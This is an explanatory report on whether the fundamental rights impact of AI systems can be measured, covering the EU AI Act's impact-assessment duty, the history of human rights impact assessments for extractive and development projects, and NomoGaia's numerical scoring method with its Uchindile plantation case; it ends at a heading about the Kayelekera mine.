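# Can the fundamental rights impact of an AI system be measured?

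## What would it mean to measure an impact on a fundamental right?

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is an organisation's written account of how an AI system it plans to use may affect people's rights, and of what it will do if things go wrong. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires some organisations to carry one out, such as a welfare agency that uses AI to help decide on benefits or a bank that uses it to score loan applicants. Assessors have done similar work since about 2002, examining how mines, oil fields and development loans affect human rights, and some of them gave the effects numerical scores.

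The AI Act reopens the question of whether such numbers mean anything. Its Article 3(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Engineers think this way about brakes and boilers, which they can test until some of them fail. But the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and courts decide by argument, not calculation, whether someone has wrongly limited a right. Judges look at the law behind the limit, its purpose, and whether a milder measure would have worked.

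Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call this a puzzle in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They point out that when the Commission prepared the Act, it said it could not quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least not in money. They add that it had published no method for calculating risk by the time they wrote. "Harm" is also a broad term. The guide *Risk levels of AI systems* from RTR, the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator, includes psychological and social damage as well as physical and economic damage.

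### Rights, interferences and violations

In EU law, fundamental rights are the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which since 2009 has bound EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Human rights are a broader set of international rights that states have accepted in treaties. Most Charter rights can lawfully be limited. Any limit on a right is an interference, but it is a violation only if it is not legally justified. To justify a limit, a government has to show that it has a basis in law, leaves the core of the right intact, and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

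EU lawmakers used this reasoning when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. In one paragraph that contains no quantities, they argue that the ban is justified because it protects the rights of others, covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and does not apply to consensual images.

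Interference also takes different forms depending on the right. For example, a city office might use an AI system to decide who qualifies for housing benefit. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies this kind of use as high-risk because a wrong decision can deprive people of their livelihood.

Detecting discrimination, which Article 21 of the Charter prohibits, requires comparing groups. Nobody can tell from one refused application whether the system treats applicants with foreign names worse than others, but refusal rates for the two groups may show it. These rates can be measured, although a gap between them does not establish whether the office can justify the difference.

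Privacy (Article 7) is different because, as Gasiola and colleagues note, a privacy harm may leave no visible evidence. The harm can be a loss of control over one's own life, fear of later misuse, or choices that a person no longer dares to make. Someone who never applies for housing benefit because she does not want the benefits office to read her bank records will not appear in the office's data.

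The right to an effective remedy (Article 47) concerns what happens after something else has gone wrong. An applicant who receives a refusal without reasons may have no practical way to challenge it. The office knows how many people appealed, but that number is hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the system makes few mistakes or that nobody understood how to appeal.

### What Article 27 requires

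The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must carry out the assessment, not the provider that developed it. *Article 27* of the Act covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.

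The duty is therefore much narrower than the high-risk category. Recruitment tools are high-risk, and the European Commission's *Employment* page lists the risk of perpetuating past discrimination as one reason. But a private retailer that uses such a tool to screen job applications does not have to carry out a FRIA.

A deployer that does owe one has to set out, before it first uses the system:

- the processes in which it will use the system;
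- for how long and how often it will use it;
- which categories of people and groups the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, in light of what the provider has disclosed;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

Only the fourth item uses the Act's definition of risk. The list does not require the deployer to quantify an effect on rights, or even to estimate how many people the system will affect, since the third item covers only categories of people. The deployer may rely on earlier assessments of similar cases, including the provider's, and must update its own when the facts change. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a template, which the Commission has so far published only as a draft.

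Deployers must comply from 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed the original date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The 2026 regulation also has looser rules for older systems. A bank that keeps using a credit-scoring system from 2026 does not have to assess it until someone significantly changes its design, while a public authority with a system of the same age has until 2 August 2030. The first FRIAs will therefore provide little information about the systems that already make decisions about people.

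### Where the FRIA comes from, and when it happens

Mantelero (2024), a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, traces the FRIA to two older instruments. One is the human rights impact assessment (HRIA), a process for identifying, understanding and addressing the harm that a project or activity does to human rights. HRIAs spread with the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies are supposed to look for such harm and deal with it. The other is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU law has required since 2018 before an organisation handles personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. Like the DPIA, the FRIA is a legal duty that an organisation must fulfil before it acts, but the range of rights it covers is closer to the HRIA's. The FRIA and DPIA overlap so much that a deployer may now copy the relevant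 parts of a DPIA into its FRIA, or refer to them.

Companies have often commissioned an HRIA in response to harm that had already occurred, as Mantelero observes, whereas a FRIA is a forecast. Measuring a future impact therefore requires a probability, and it must be clear what event that probability refers to. Gasiola and colleagues use a weather report to show how this can be unclear. A 40 per cent chance of rain may mean that it rained on 40 per cent of similar days in the past, or that rain will fall for about 40 per cent of today, in which case some rain is almost certain.

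The same ambiguity affects the housing office. Suppose its system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly refusing each applicant, and the office handles 5,000 applications a year. If the errors are independent, the chance that the office wrongly refuses at least one person during the year is 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or more than 99 per cent. Both figures are correct, and an office that wants a reassuring assessment can report the smaller one. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking". They add that an organisation which estimates probability only from past frequency has a reason to collect little data, because a harm that nobody has recorded gets a probability of zero.

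After harm has occurred, there is no need to estimate its probability. Investigators can examine decisions, interview the people concerned and establish whether someone broke the law. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes an infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, which is a yes-or-no finding. That finding leaves open how bad the harm was and how much of it the system caused. The system's share depends on the baseline, meaning the state of people's rights before the system was introduced.

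### Four kinds of scale

Measuring something means assigning numbers or labels to it by a rule, so that relations among the labels match relations among the things measured. How the labels can validly be used depends on which relations the rule preserves. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens used this principle to sort scales into four kinds.

| Scale | What it preserves | Everyday example | Arithmetic it permits |
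|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Blood groups | Counting the cases in each group and finding the most common group |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Finishing places in a race | Comparing higher with lower and finding the middle case (the median) |
| Interval | Equal distances as well | Temperature in Celsius | Subtracting and averaging |
| Ratio | A true zero as well | Weight in kilograms | Multiplying and dividing, so that "twice as much" has a meaning |

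Finishing places in a race are the same whether the winner led by a second or by an hour. Temperatures in Celsius, by contrast, have equal steps, but 20 degrees is still not twice as warm as 10, as is clear when the same temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit and become 68 and 50.

People use "measuring" an effect on rights to refer to several activities. One is counting, such as counting the refusals that a tribunal later overturns. Counts are on a ratio scale, so forty overturned refusals are twice as many as twenty, but the count does not measure the amount of injustice. Another is describing who is affected and how, without putting the cases in order. A third is ranking the cases, for instance by rating a wrongful refusal as a more severe harm than a month's delay.

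An assessor who scores impacts replaces the ranks with numbers and calculates with them, as if the distances between ranks were known. Suppose system A has a low impact on privacy and a high impact on effective remedy, while system B has a medium impact on both. If low, medium and high become 1, 2 and 3, both systems average 2. With 1, 2 and 5, system A looks worse, averaging 3 against 2. With 1, 4 and 5, system B looks worse, averaging 4 against 3. All three sets of numbers preserve the ranking, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer one of them.

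An assessment can stop at ranking impacts. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an ethics note for EU-funded researchers, rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right. It uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). The note is advisory and is not official EU guidance.

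### Three questions that the debate merges

People who argue about whether rights impacts can be measured are often asking different questions. Some ask whether anyone can describe an impact reliably. Others ask whether impacts can be ranked, or whether it makes sense to add them, average them or trade them off against one another. These questions may well have different answers.

A description is reliable if two assessors working separately from the same facts would give much the same account. Gasiola and colleagues note that the market price of a piece of property may not capture what it is worth to its owner, and that courts may take perceived harm into account. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree because one spoke to the people affected and the other read the files. The Act leaves that choice to the deployer. Recital 96 only suggests that deployers could involve representatives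 of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

Ranking looks easiest within a single right. Most people would agree that keeping an applicant's bank records for ten years is a graver interference with privacy than keeping them for a month, although some legal scholars doubt that rights come in degrees at all. Ranking is harder across rights, for example when comparing ten years of stored bank records with a refusal letter that gives no reasons. Gasiola and colleagues argue that each time a court decides that one right outweighs another, it reveals an ordering, and that an observer who follows enough decisions can work out how much weight courts give to each factor. This seems too quick, because a court that puts data protection above the freedom to conduct a business does so on the facts of one case. Orderings from different cases can be combined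 only if the facts that decided them are comparable. An ordering also doesn't show how much more one interest weighs than another, since any set of numbers that rises in the same order fits it equally well.

Adding and trading off demand the most. The obvious way to "combine" probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible harm and sum the results, which statisticians call expected risk:

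Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E and s(E) is its severity. For the products to be comparable, severity needs a ratio scale, with a true zero and a constant unit. Money is the usual candidate, and courts sometimes award it for violations of rights. In *Bindl v Commission* an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. That sum settles what the Commission owes, but an interference compensated with €800 is not necessarily twice as grave. Gasiola and colleagues also consider money alien to rights such as freedom of expression.

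Even if severity had a unit, multiplying it by probability would make a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm rated 1,000 equal to an even chance of a harm rated 2. Gasiola and colleagues doubt that the Act weighs risks this way. With some exceptions, it prohibits the police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, regardless of how probable harm is in a given case. They conclude that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor begins with severity and considers probability only for systems above some threshold. They recommend also weighing the system's purpose and the costs of regulation. The severity-first step requires the assessor only to rank harms by severity and set the threshold.

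## How do mining, oil and development projects assess their effects on human rights?

The severity-first approach that Gasiola and colleagues find in the AI Act has been the international standard for companies since 2011, when the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. By then, a few mining and energy companies had commissioned human rights impact assessments (HRIAs).

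### From Tangguh to the Danish toolbox

The earliest proposals were for development agencies, not companies. In *Walking the Talk* (2016), Mungoven, a UN human rights official, traces the idea to 1979, when the UN Secretary-General recommended that UN agencies write a "human rights impact statement" before starting a development project. Nobody took up the idea for more than a decade.

BP was the first company to commission an HRIA, in about 2002, for Tangguh, a liquefied natural gas project in the Indonesian region of West Papua. In *Corporate HRIA*, Wielga (2012) dates the start of company practice to this assessment. Wielga directs NomoGaia, a US non-profit that pays for its own assessments of company projects. BP published only a short summary of the conclusions and recommendations, so outsiders could not check how the assessors had reached them.

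Accusations against many companies created pressure for a general standard. Kemp and Vanclay (2013) single out Shell's operations in Nigeria in *Human rights and impact assessment*. In 1995, after a sham trial, the country's military government executed the activist Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others who had campaigned against the government and the oil companies. Critics accused Shell of complicity. A 2003 UN draft would have given companies the same range of human rights duties as states, but the UN never adopted it. In 2005 the UN appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, to clarify companies' human rights responsibilities.

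Under Ruggie's Guiding Principles, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies must avoid infringing human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. A company meets its responsibility through "human rights due diligence", which means assessing its actual and potential impacts, acting on the findings, tracking whether the response works, and telling people what it has done. Ruggie did not require an HRIA by name, but Harrison (2013) pointed out in *Establishing a meaningful human rights due diligence process for corporations* that due diligence has the same core steps as an HRIA, and expected most companies to use HRIAs to comply.

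In late 2012 Harrison could point to only two public assessments that companies had commissioned, the Tangguh summary and a full report on the Marlin gold mine in Guatemala. Yahoo! and Nestlé had both announced that they carried out HRIAs, but neither had published an assessment or a method.

The World Bank's *Human Rights Impact Assessments* (2013), a review written mainly by Eitan Felner, reports that the only existing database held 28 full human rights impact assessments of projects in developing countries. Civil society organisations had carried out 26 of them and companies two. Felner warned that companies often don't publish their assessments, so they may have done more. The count of published company assessments may also be slightly low, because Mungoven dates one on tourism in Kenya, by the Swiss travel company Kuoni, to 2012.

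More reports have appeared since. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Examples of implementation & uses* includes two 2015 reports by the dairy company Arla, on Nigeria and Senegal. But Wielga wrote in *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2016) that published HRIAs were the exception.

The most detailed guide to the method comes from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, a national human rights institution that has carried out many HRIAs itself. It released a trial version, the *HRIA Guidance and Toolbox*, in 2016, after expert reviewers had commented on two drafts. The current edition, *Human Rights Impact Assessment Guidance and Toolbox* (Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), is written for single large sites such as a factory, a mine or a gas plant. Its ten criteria for a good HRIA cover the process as well as the findings, so an assessment that reached correct conclusions without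 involving the people affected would still fall short.

### What happens in an assessment

The World Bank study divides an assessment into nine stages, Mungoven's summary into seven and the Danish toolbox into five, but the tasks are much the same. Götzmann and colleagues describe eleven assessments that the Danish Institute carried out with Nestlé between 2010 and 2015, each of which took about six or seven months.

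Assessors begin by deciding what to look at, a step called scoping. For Nestlé this took two to three months. The team researched risks in the country, wrote questionnaires, and chose which sites, suppliers and commodities to include. Scoping produces a list of rights that may be at risk and the people who hold them, which limits what the later steps can find. Kuoni's assessment in Kenya covered hotels and other accommodation, so it could not detect harm elsewhere in the company's supply chain.

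Assessors next draw up a baseline from laws, statistics and earlier studies. The baseline can include measurements if someone has collected them. Residents near a Dole pineapple plantation in Costa Rica told NomoGaia's assessors that the farming was lowering the water table. Wielga reports that the assessors could not verify this because neither the company nor the government had recorded changes in the water level.

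Even with a good baseline, assessors still have to decide what counts as harm. Mungoven notes that HRIAs compare conditions with human rights standards, not with the status quo. Suppose a village had no clean water before a mine opened and has none now. Comparing the village before and after would show no effect from the mine, but comparing it with the standard would show an unmet right, for which the state may be responsible.

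Fieldwork for Nestlé took two to three weeks in each country. The team typically held 70 to 80 interviews, some with groups, and spoke to managers, workers, suppliers, community members and outside experts. Interviews and site visits can show that a harm occurs and how it comes about, for instance that a contractor withholds pay. They are poor evidence of how common the harm is, because the people interviewed are not a random sample.

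A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret, because it may mean either that a company treats people well or that they cannot speak freely. Kemp and Vanclay point out that in some countries people risk persecution for suggesting that a company has abused their rights, and that in some cultures women cannot meet outsiders unless men are present.

The assessors then analyse the impacts by comparing their findings with human rights standards and deciding how the company is involved. It may cause a harm itself, contribute to it, or be linked to it through a supplier or another business partner. The result is a reasoned judgement, and its weakest part is often the conclusion about what the company caused. In Kenya, Kuoni's assessors struggled to separate the company's effects from those of the tourism industry as a whole.

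Human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) rarely use numbers. Felner found that writers on HRIAs recommend both quantitative and qualitative indicators, but that assessors rely almost entirely on qualitative ones, usually lists of questions. NomoGaia, which scores each impact for intensity and extent, is an exception. Wielga suggests that assessors have found it hard to borrow methods from environmental work because effects on rights are harder to quantify than effects on soil, air or water.

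For each harm, the team recommends a response. Götzmann and colleagues prefer avoiding the harm first, then reducing it, then restoring what people have lost, and only then remedying what remains. They warn against equating compensation with mitigation or remedy. Nestlé's local subsidiaries had about a month to set deadlines and name the people responsible. Someone can check whether the promises in the resulting plan are kept, but the plan contains no new evidence about rights.

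Outsiders can tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one only if the company publishes the report, which sets out the evidence and reasoning. Harrison argues that companies should publish the full method and results of every HRIA, and that any omission should be narrow and justified, such as leaving out the name of an informant who could be in danger.

Follow-up can give the best evidence of change because it compares the same place at two points in time. When NomoGaia assessed a tree plantation in Uchindile, Tanzania, the owner, Green Resources, reacted coolly to the criticism. Some months later a worker set fire to 100 acres of eucalyptus, citing many of the grievances NomoGaia had raised, and management quickly adopted the recommendations. According to Wielga, a return visit 18 months later found higher wages, midday meals, better transport and much less discontent. The comparison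 documents the improvements well, but NomoGaia was evaluating the results of its own advice, and the comparison cannot show whether management acted because of the assessment or the fire.

### Why severity comes before likelihood

Ruggie's test of severity has three parts. Scale is how grave the harm is. Scope is how many people it affects. Irremediable character is the extent to which those people cannot be restored to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one.

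Suppose guards at a mine may shoot a protester, and trucks from the same mine cover a town of 2,000 people in dust. The shooting would be worse in scale and could not be undone, while the dust is worse in scope but can be reduced by paving the road. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with both at once should start with the most severe impacts and those that could not be remedied later if it delayed.

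That rule leaves out likelihood, whereas an ordinary corporate risk register multiplies the likelihood of each event by its cost. This can make sense for a company, which can spread its losses over many sites and years, but the protester cannot spread the loss of a life. Kemp and Vanclay describe the change from considering risks to the business to considering risks to people as a 180-degree turn.

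Two other reasons support ranking threats by severity before likelihood. First, a company owes respect to each person separately, and under the Guiding Principles good works in one place do not offset abuse in another. Similarly, the low odds of a killing do not offset its gravity. Second, a company can correct a bad estimate of likelihood as it learns more, but not an irremediable harm. Likelihood still helps decide which of several equally severe threats to tackle first.

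The test is limited as a measurement because the Guiding Principles contain no rule for weighing scale against scope. Two assessors could rank the shooting and the dust differently without either making a mistake, although most people would put the shooting first. Ruggie's commentary also makes severity relative to the other impacts the same company has identified. The worst impact on a hotel's list may be milder than the tenth-worst on a mine's, so ranks cannot be compared across companies. Götzmann and colleagues add that the ranking should reflect the views of the people affected, so it depends partly on those people's judgement as well as the assessor's.

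### Who leads the assessment

Company-led assessments have the best access to sites, managers and documents. The company usually pays the consultants, though, and Wielga considers bias a fundamental problem because the method is unsettled and some of the analysis is unavoidably subjective. Mungoven says companies often look at risks to their own investment or reputation. Nestlé and Kuoni both published frank accounts of their assessments, but Mungoven thinks it is no coincidence that both are in lower-risk sectors and had relatively positive findings. The assessments companies publish are probably not typical.

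Communities and NGOs usually assess a project after harm has become visible. Felner found that 22 of 26 assessments by civil society organisations covered projects or policies already under way. These groups often lack the company's data, and in one case in Tibet the company took no part. But they can investigate causes that no single company would examine. For example, a group of NGOs linked forced evictions on Cambodian sugar plantations to a European Union trade scheme that guaranteed growers a minimum price averaging three times the world price.

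Governments have more often assessed their own policies than company projects. British public authorities produced many "equality impact assessments", which examine effects on groups such as women, ethnic minorities and disabled people. Harrison describes most of them as box-ticking, with little evidence or consultation and little effect on decisions. Courts criticised several, but the general standard stayed poor. In 2011 the European Commission told its officials to identify which rights a proposal would affect, how far it would interfere with them, and whether the interference was necessary and proportionate. Mungoven feared that the Commission's checklist would also lead to box-ticking.

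A sector-wide assessment covers a whole industry in one country. The Danish Institute and its partners did this for oil and gas, telecommunications, tourism and mining in Myanmar. These assessments are useful for identifying cumulative harm that an assessment of a single project would miss, such as the combined demand of twenty hotels on one water supply.

Cordes, Szoke-Burke and Bansal (2019) observe in *Collaborative and participatory approaches to HRIA* that companies and the people affected by their projects tend to see an assessment led by the other side as biased or unconvincing. Sometimes a company and a civil society organisation have commissioned rival human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) of the same project. Some practitioners have proposed joint assessments, but it is difficult to settle who would convene and pay for them.

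### How an HRIA differs from environmental and social assessment

Human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) took most of their steps from environmental and social impact assessment, and differ mainly in the standard that assessors apply. Felner cites NomoGaia's example of schooling. A social assessment can establish education levels near a project, but it does not examine whether the right to education is being met, who has a duty to fulfil it, or whether people can seek a remedy.

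A social assessment weighs benefits as well as harms, so assessors may accept losses for a few households if the district as a whole gains. Human rights standards limit such trade-offs, so Götzmann and colleagues restrict an HRIA to adverse impacts. The World Bank study includes positive impacts, and NomoGaia rates both. If a single score includes benefits, it can hide a serious harm.

HRIAs also cover topics that the older assessments often omit, such as the conduct of security guards, the working conditions of contractors' employees, and grievances left over from a site's previous owner.

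Most countries require environmental assessments by law, normally in public and before construction begins. Most human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) have been voluntary and done after the event, and in 2016 Wielga knew of no country that required them. The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is closer to environmental assessment, because the law requires it and it must be done before the AI system is used.

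Many companies prefer to add human rights to an environmental and social assessment instead of carrying out a separate human rights impact assessment. This saves money and spares communities a second round of interviews. Kemp and Vanclay worry that human rights will then have to share limited space with other issues in the social assessment, which is already weaker than the environmental part.

### What lenders require

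Norway's development agency published a human rights screening handbook as early as 2001. Germany's development ministry went further and required an appraisal of human rights risks before it commissions any project. Mungoven judged this probably the most rigorous procedure of any national donor.

The World Bank has studied HRIAs but has not required them. A trust fund financed mainly by the Nordic countries commissioned the 2013 review, which carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the Bank's. Mungoven attributes the Bank's caution to its position that human rights are "political" and therefore outside its mandate. A few months after the review, Human Rights Watch (2013) urged the Bank to adopt human rights impact assessments, citing its involvement in Ethiopia, where the government was forcibly resettling villagers. The Bank's 2018 safeguards mention human rights in an opening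 vision statement, but the assessment they require of borrowers is an environmental and social one.

The 2012 Performance Standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, require borrowers to assess environmental and social risks and, in some cases, to obtain the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples. Wielga interpreted the standards as requiring an HRIA for some high-risk investments, but they state only that specific human rights due diligence "may be appropriate" in limited high-risk circumstances. The IFC also helped to publish a guide to HRIAs in 2010, but borrowers don't have to follow it.

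Many commercial banks have signed the Equator Principles, a voluntary code that draws on the IFC's standards and covers the financing of large projects. Since 2020 the code has called for clients to cover potential harm to human rights in their environmental and social assessment, but a separate HRIA remains optional.

Shareholders have sometimes demanded an HRIA when lenders did not. The IFC approved a $45 million loan for the Marlin mine in 2004, and the mine opened the next year without an HRIA. Kemp and Vanclay recount that the owner, Goldcorp, commissioned one only after a group of ethical investors, including Swedish and Canadian pension funds, sent a delegation to Guatemala in 2008 and called for an independent assessment.

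## What happened when assessors scored those effects with numbers?

NomoGaia, the non-profit that Wielga directs, gave numerical scores to the human rights impacts of company projects and later scored them again. Kendyl Salcito, Wielga and five co-authors published the method in *Assessing human rights impacts in corporate development projects* (2013). Salcito's doctoral thesis, *Rights incorporated* (2015), reprints that paper and follows its two test cases, the Uchindile tree plantation in Tanzania and a uranium mine in Malawi, for longer. The companies gave the assessors access but did not promise to act on the findings.

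### From 306 topics to five colours

The assessors fill in a spreadsheet of 306 topics covering labour, health, the environment, politics and law, and economic, social and cultural life. Of these, 159 concern the context, meaning conditions in the country and the area, 106 concern the project, and 41 concern the company that runs it. For each topic an assessor enters a finding, its source, the rights and people it concerns, and a score:

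Score = ± (intensity × extent)

Intensity and extent are each scored 1, 3 or 5. Intensity combines how severely the impact changes one person's life with how far the company is responsible for it. Extent is how widely the impact spreads among the people the project is likely to affect. Improvements score positive and harms negative, with harms ranging from −1 for the mildest to −25 for the worst.

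Because the score combines severity with responsibility, −9 may stand for a moderate harm that the company caused alone or a grave one to which it contributed only a little. In a later chapter of the thesis, Salcito counts the company's complicity under extent instead, which can change the result.

In a sample entry printed by Salcito and her co-authors, an assessor gave hiring and promotion at a jewellery company a score of +5. Just over half the workforce was female, and the company had won an award for its non-discriminatory practices. But its staff reviews also took "behaviour" into account, and managers regarded workers who knew about unions as badly behaved. The assessor had therefore offset a harm to one group against a benefit to another within a single score, before any averaging.

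For each right, the assessors take the arithmetic mean of the relevant project and company scores. They then convert this mean, which falls between −25 and +25, into a colour.

| Colour | Mean score | Meaning in the 2013 method |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −25 to −12 | Severe harm to the right, enough to put the project itself at risk |
| Orange | −12 to −0.5 | The project could harm the right |
| Yellow | −0.5 to +0.5 | Mixed or uncertain effects, which need monitoring |
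| Green | +0.5 to +12 | The project is likely to benefit the right |
| Blue | +12 to +25 | The project greatly improves the right |

The yellow band is narrow because good and bad effects were rarely found to cancel out exactly. The outer cut-offs are at 12 because a plot of NomoGaia's existing ratings showed a natural break there. NomoGaia had completed five assessments by the end of 2012, so the line between moderate and severe harm comes from how a small set of earlier ratings happened to cluster, not from human rights law. The definition of red also reintroduces risk to the business, which the Guiding Principles had separated from risk to people.

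Where data are missing or untrustworthy, the assessors add a grey mark for medium uncertainty or a black one for high uncertainty. They then return to the site and present their findings to groups of similar people, such as women or contract workers, who discuss whether the findings are plausible. The assessors finalise the report once people agree. These discussions help catch missing facts and misunderstandings, but they are a weaker check on the scores. A villager can confirm that the stream makes people ill but has no particular reason to score that as a 9 or a 15.

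### Why they used numbers, and which ones they withheld

Salcito and her co-authors argue that companies need numbers to see how they affect rights and what to fix first, and that written accounts alone do not lead them to act. They did not test this by comparing companies given scores with companies given only text. They also report that companies that disliked a rating repeatedly checked it against the written findings, which suggests that companies still needed the text to be persuaded.

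The assessors score the context topics too, which gives a baseline rating for each right. NomoGaia leaves these ratings out of the final report because a bad score for the host country could hurt the people the assessment is meant to help. Some governments respond to criticism of their human rights record with more repression or less welfare spending. The ratings also cover only the area around the project, and readers could mistake them for ratings of the whole country.

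This is a reasonable precaution, but readers get the baseline in words and the impact as a number, so they cannot check the change that the number is supposed to represent. More than half of the 306 scores are not shown.

NomoGaia also has a rule for places where conditions were already abusive. If local wages are too low to live on and a company pays slightly more, but still not enough, its rating can rise from red to orange. The rating cannot become positive until workers can support themselves, because until then the company is profiting from the low wages around it. This stops a company from earning a positive rating just for being a little better than its neighbours. It also makes the scores harder to interpret, since each one reflects comparisons with existing conditions, regional or global averages, and a UN standard of adequacy.

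### How an average hides the worst harm

Suppose assessors score three topics under plantation workers' right to favourable working conditions. The company takes workers to the fields on trailers that overturn and kill people, which scores −25. It also serves a free midday meal and gives paid holidays, which score +9 each.

(−25 + 9 + 9) ÷ 3 ≈ −2.3

The rating is orange, which officially means that the project could harm the right, even though workers are already dying. The worst score the method allows falls in the second-worst colour, much closer to yellow than to red.

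Averaging can have this effect even without any benefits. If two trivial harms, each scoring −1, replace the meal and the holidays, the mean is −9, which is still orange. If the assessors had missed those two harms, the mean would have been −25 and the rating red, so finding more harm improved the company's rating.

Salcito and her co-authors chose the scores 1, 3 and 5 so that severe impacts would stand out without dominating, and they write that 0, 2 and 4 or 1, 5 and 10 would have worked just as well. But one worst-case harm and three medium benefits average +0.5 on their scale, −1 with 0, 2 and 4, and −6.25 with 1, 5 and 10. This is a general problem with doing arithmetic on ranks.

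Averaging also conflicts with Salcito's observation, elsewhere in the thesis, that one violently suppressed protest may be enough to show that freedom of expression is not respected, however many protesters it involved. If so, a single grave finding should be able to determine the rating for a right, whatever else the assessors found.

In the field, the assessors noticed that harms and benefits often fell on different groups, so they sometimes gave one right two ratings. NomoGaia's *In-Depth Assessment of Human Rights Impacts*, a guidance note from 2026, makes this standard by calculating a separate average for each group under each right. That stops villagers' higher incomes from cancelling out illness among workers in the dormitories. Separate averages do not help in the trailer example, where all three effects fall on the same people and the same right. Printing the worst single score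 next to each average would be a simple remedy. Under the note, assessors should also consider whether a harm can be undone, but the scoring grid still contains only intensity and extent.

### Uchindile: a rejected report and a fire

Green Resources, the Norwegian owner of the Uchindile plantation, sells wood and carbon credits. Several certification bodies had approved its operations. NomoGaia chose the site because the company was about to start harvesting, which would change the work and its effects. The assessors held 39 interviews and six focus groups with current and former workers, workers' wives and other villagers. They slept in the community, walked with people to work and to fetch water, and surveyed the cost of living.

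Village heads gave permission for the interviews and sometimes supervised them, and company staff translated some of the early ones. The team registered the study only in 2013, more than four years after it began, in ISRCTN's *Human Rights Impact Assessment of harvesting operations at Green Resources’ Uchindile Forest* (2013), where they called the first round a "quasi-journalistic investigation". The registration is therefore not evidence that the assessors had decided in advance what they would count as a change.

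The first report, *Green Resources Human Rights Impact Assessment* (Salcito, Wielga and Wise, 29 October 2009), gave the plantation four red ratings, four orange, three yellow and no positive ones. The red ratings were for working conditions, union rights, company dormitories, and pay and living standards. The ratings gave the company a short list of what to fix first, which was their purpose.

The assessors based the red ratings on visits and conversations. Company documents promised solar power and clean water in the dormitories, but the assessors found neither. Men slept three to a bed, and workers drank from a stream at the bottom of a steep hill. Some workers had been classed as "temporary" for ten years. People told the assessors that management had moved the plantation's union leader to another site, and that workers who complained lost their jobs.

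The colours also left out some of what the assessors had learned. Wielga and colleagues called the company's failure to act on HIV a severe violation of its responsibilities, but rated it orange. They listed the right to food among the rights the project did not significantly affect, although they noted in the same table that food security had worsened in the village of Kitete, where wild pigs ate the crops that plantation workers could no longer guard.

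Green Resources rejected the findings and broke off contact. The fire and the reforms that Wielga has described came later, but the published dates cannot all be right. Salcito dates most of the interviews with affected people to February 2010, but puts the fire in October 2009, several months after the company had disregarded the results. The first report also dates from October 2009, although the company may have seen a draft earlier. That report describes conditions at the site in September 2009 and already contains many of the findings that Salcito assigns to the February 2010 visit, so the main interviews probably took place in 2009. The accounts also disagree about the size of the fire, which was more than 100 hectares according to Salcito and 100 acres (about 40 hectares) according to Wielga.

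Salcito and her co-authors write that the assessment had shown violence or arson to be likely. But in the 2009 report, Wielga and colleagues saw "little risk" that the communities would become violent. They expected theft, and added that relations might not stay peaceful if the strain continued. So Uchindile is weak evidence that this kind of assessment can predict trouble.

The scores are easier to defend as a way to track change. When the assessors returned in November 2010, most ratings had improved, but the HIV rating had fallen from orange to red. The company had brought in workers from a district where about 16 per cent of adults had HIV to live in dormitories at Uchindile, where the rate was about 6 per cent. This would have been easy to miss by looking only at the higher wages and new school buildings. The general health rating stayed negative although the company had removed several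 hazards. A mean score can rise from −11 to −1 and still be rated orange.

Comparison over time also needs a fixed starting point, but Salcito's account of the first round is inconsistent. Salcito reports in one chapter that the round found no net impact on environmental rights, and in the next that it found a positive one.

By the third round, in 2013 and 2014, the assessors were rating ten groups separately. Villagers in Uchindile had gained from higher wages and more attention from local politicians. Workers in the dormitories had lost transport and, for part of the year, a daily meal, and their beds were broken. A single rating for everyone would have obscured these differences. Salcito also found that the company had repeated one dormitory's problems in new ones. Clear priorities did not guarantee that the company would act on them. In its own summary, NomoGaia credits the company with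 supplying water to the dormitories, but reports that they were still overcrowded and that HIV remained unaddressed.

### Kayelekera: good ratings and missing water data

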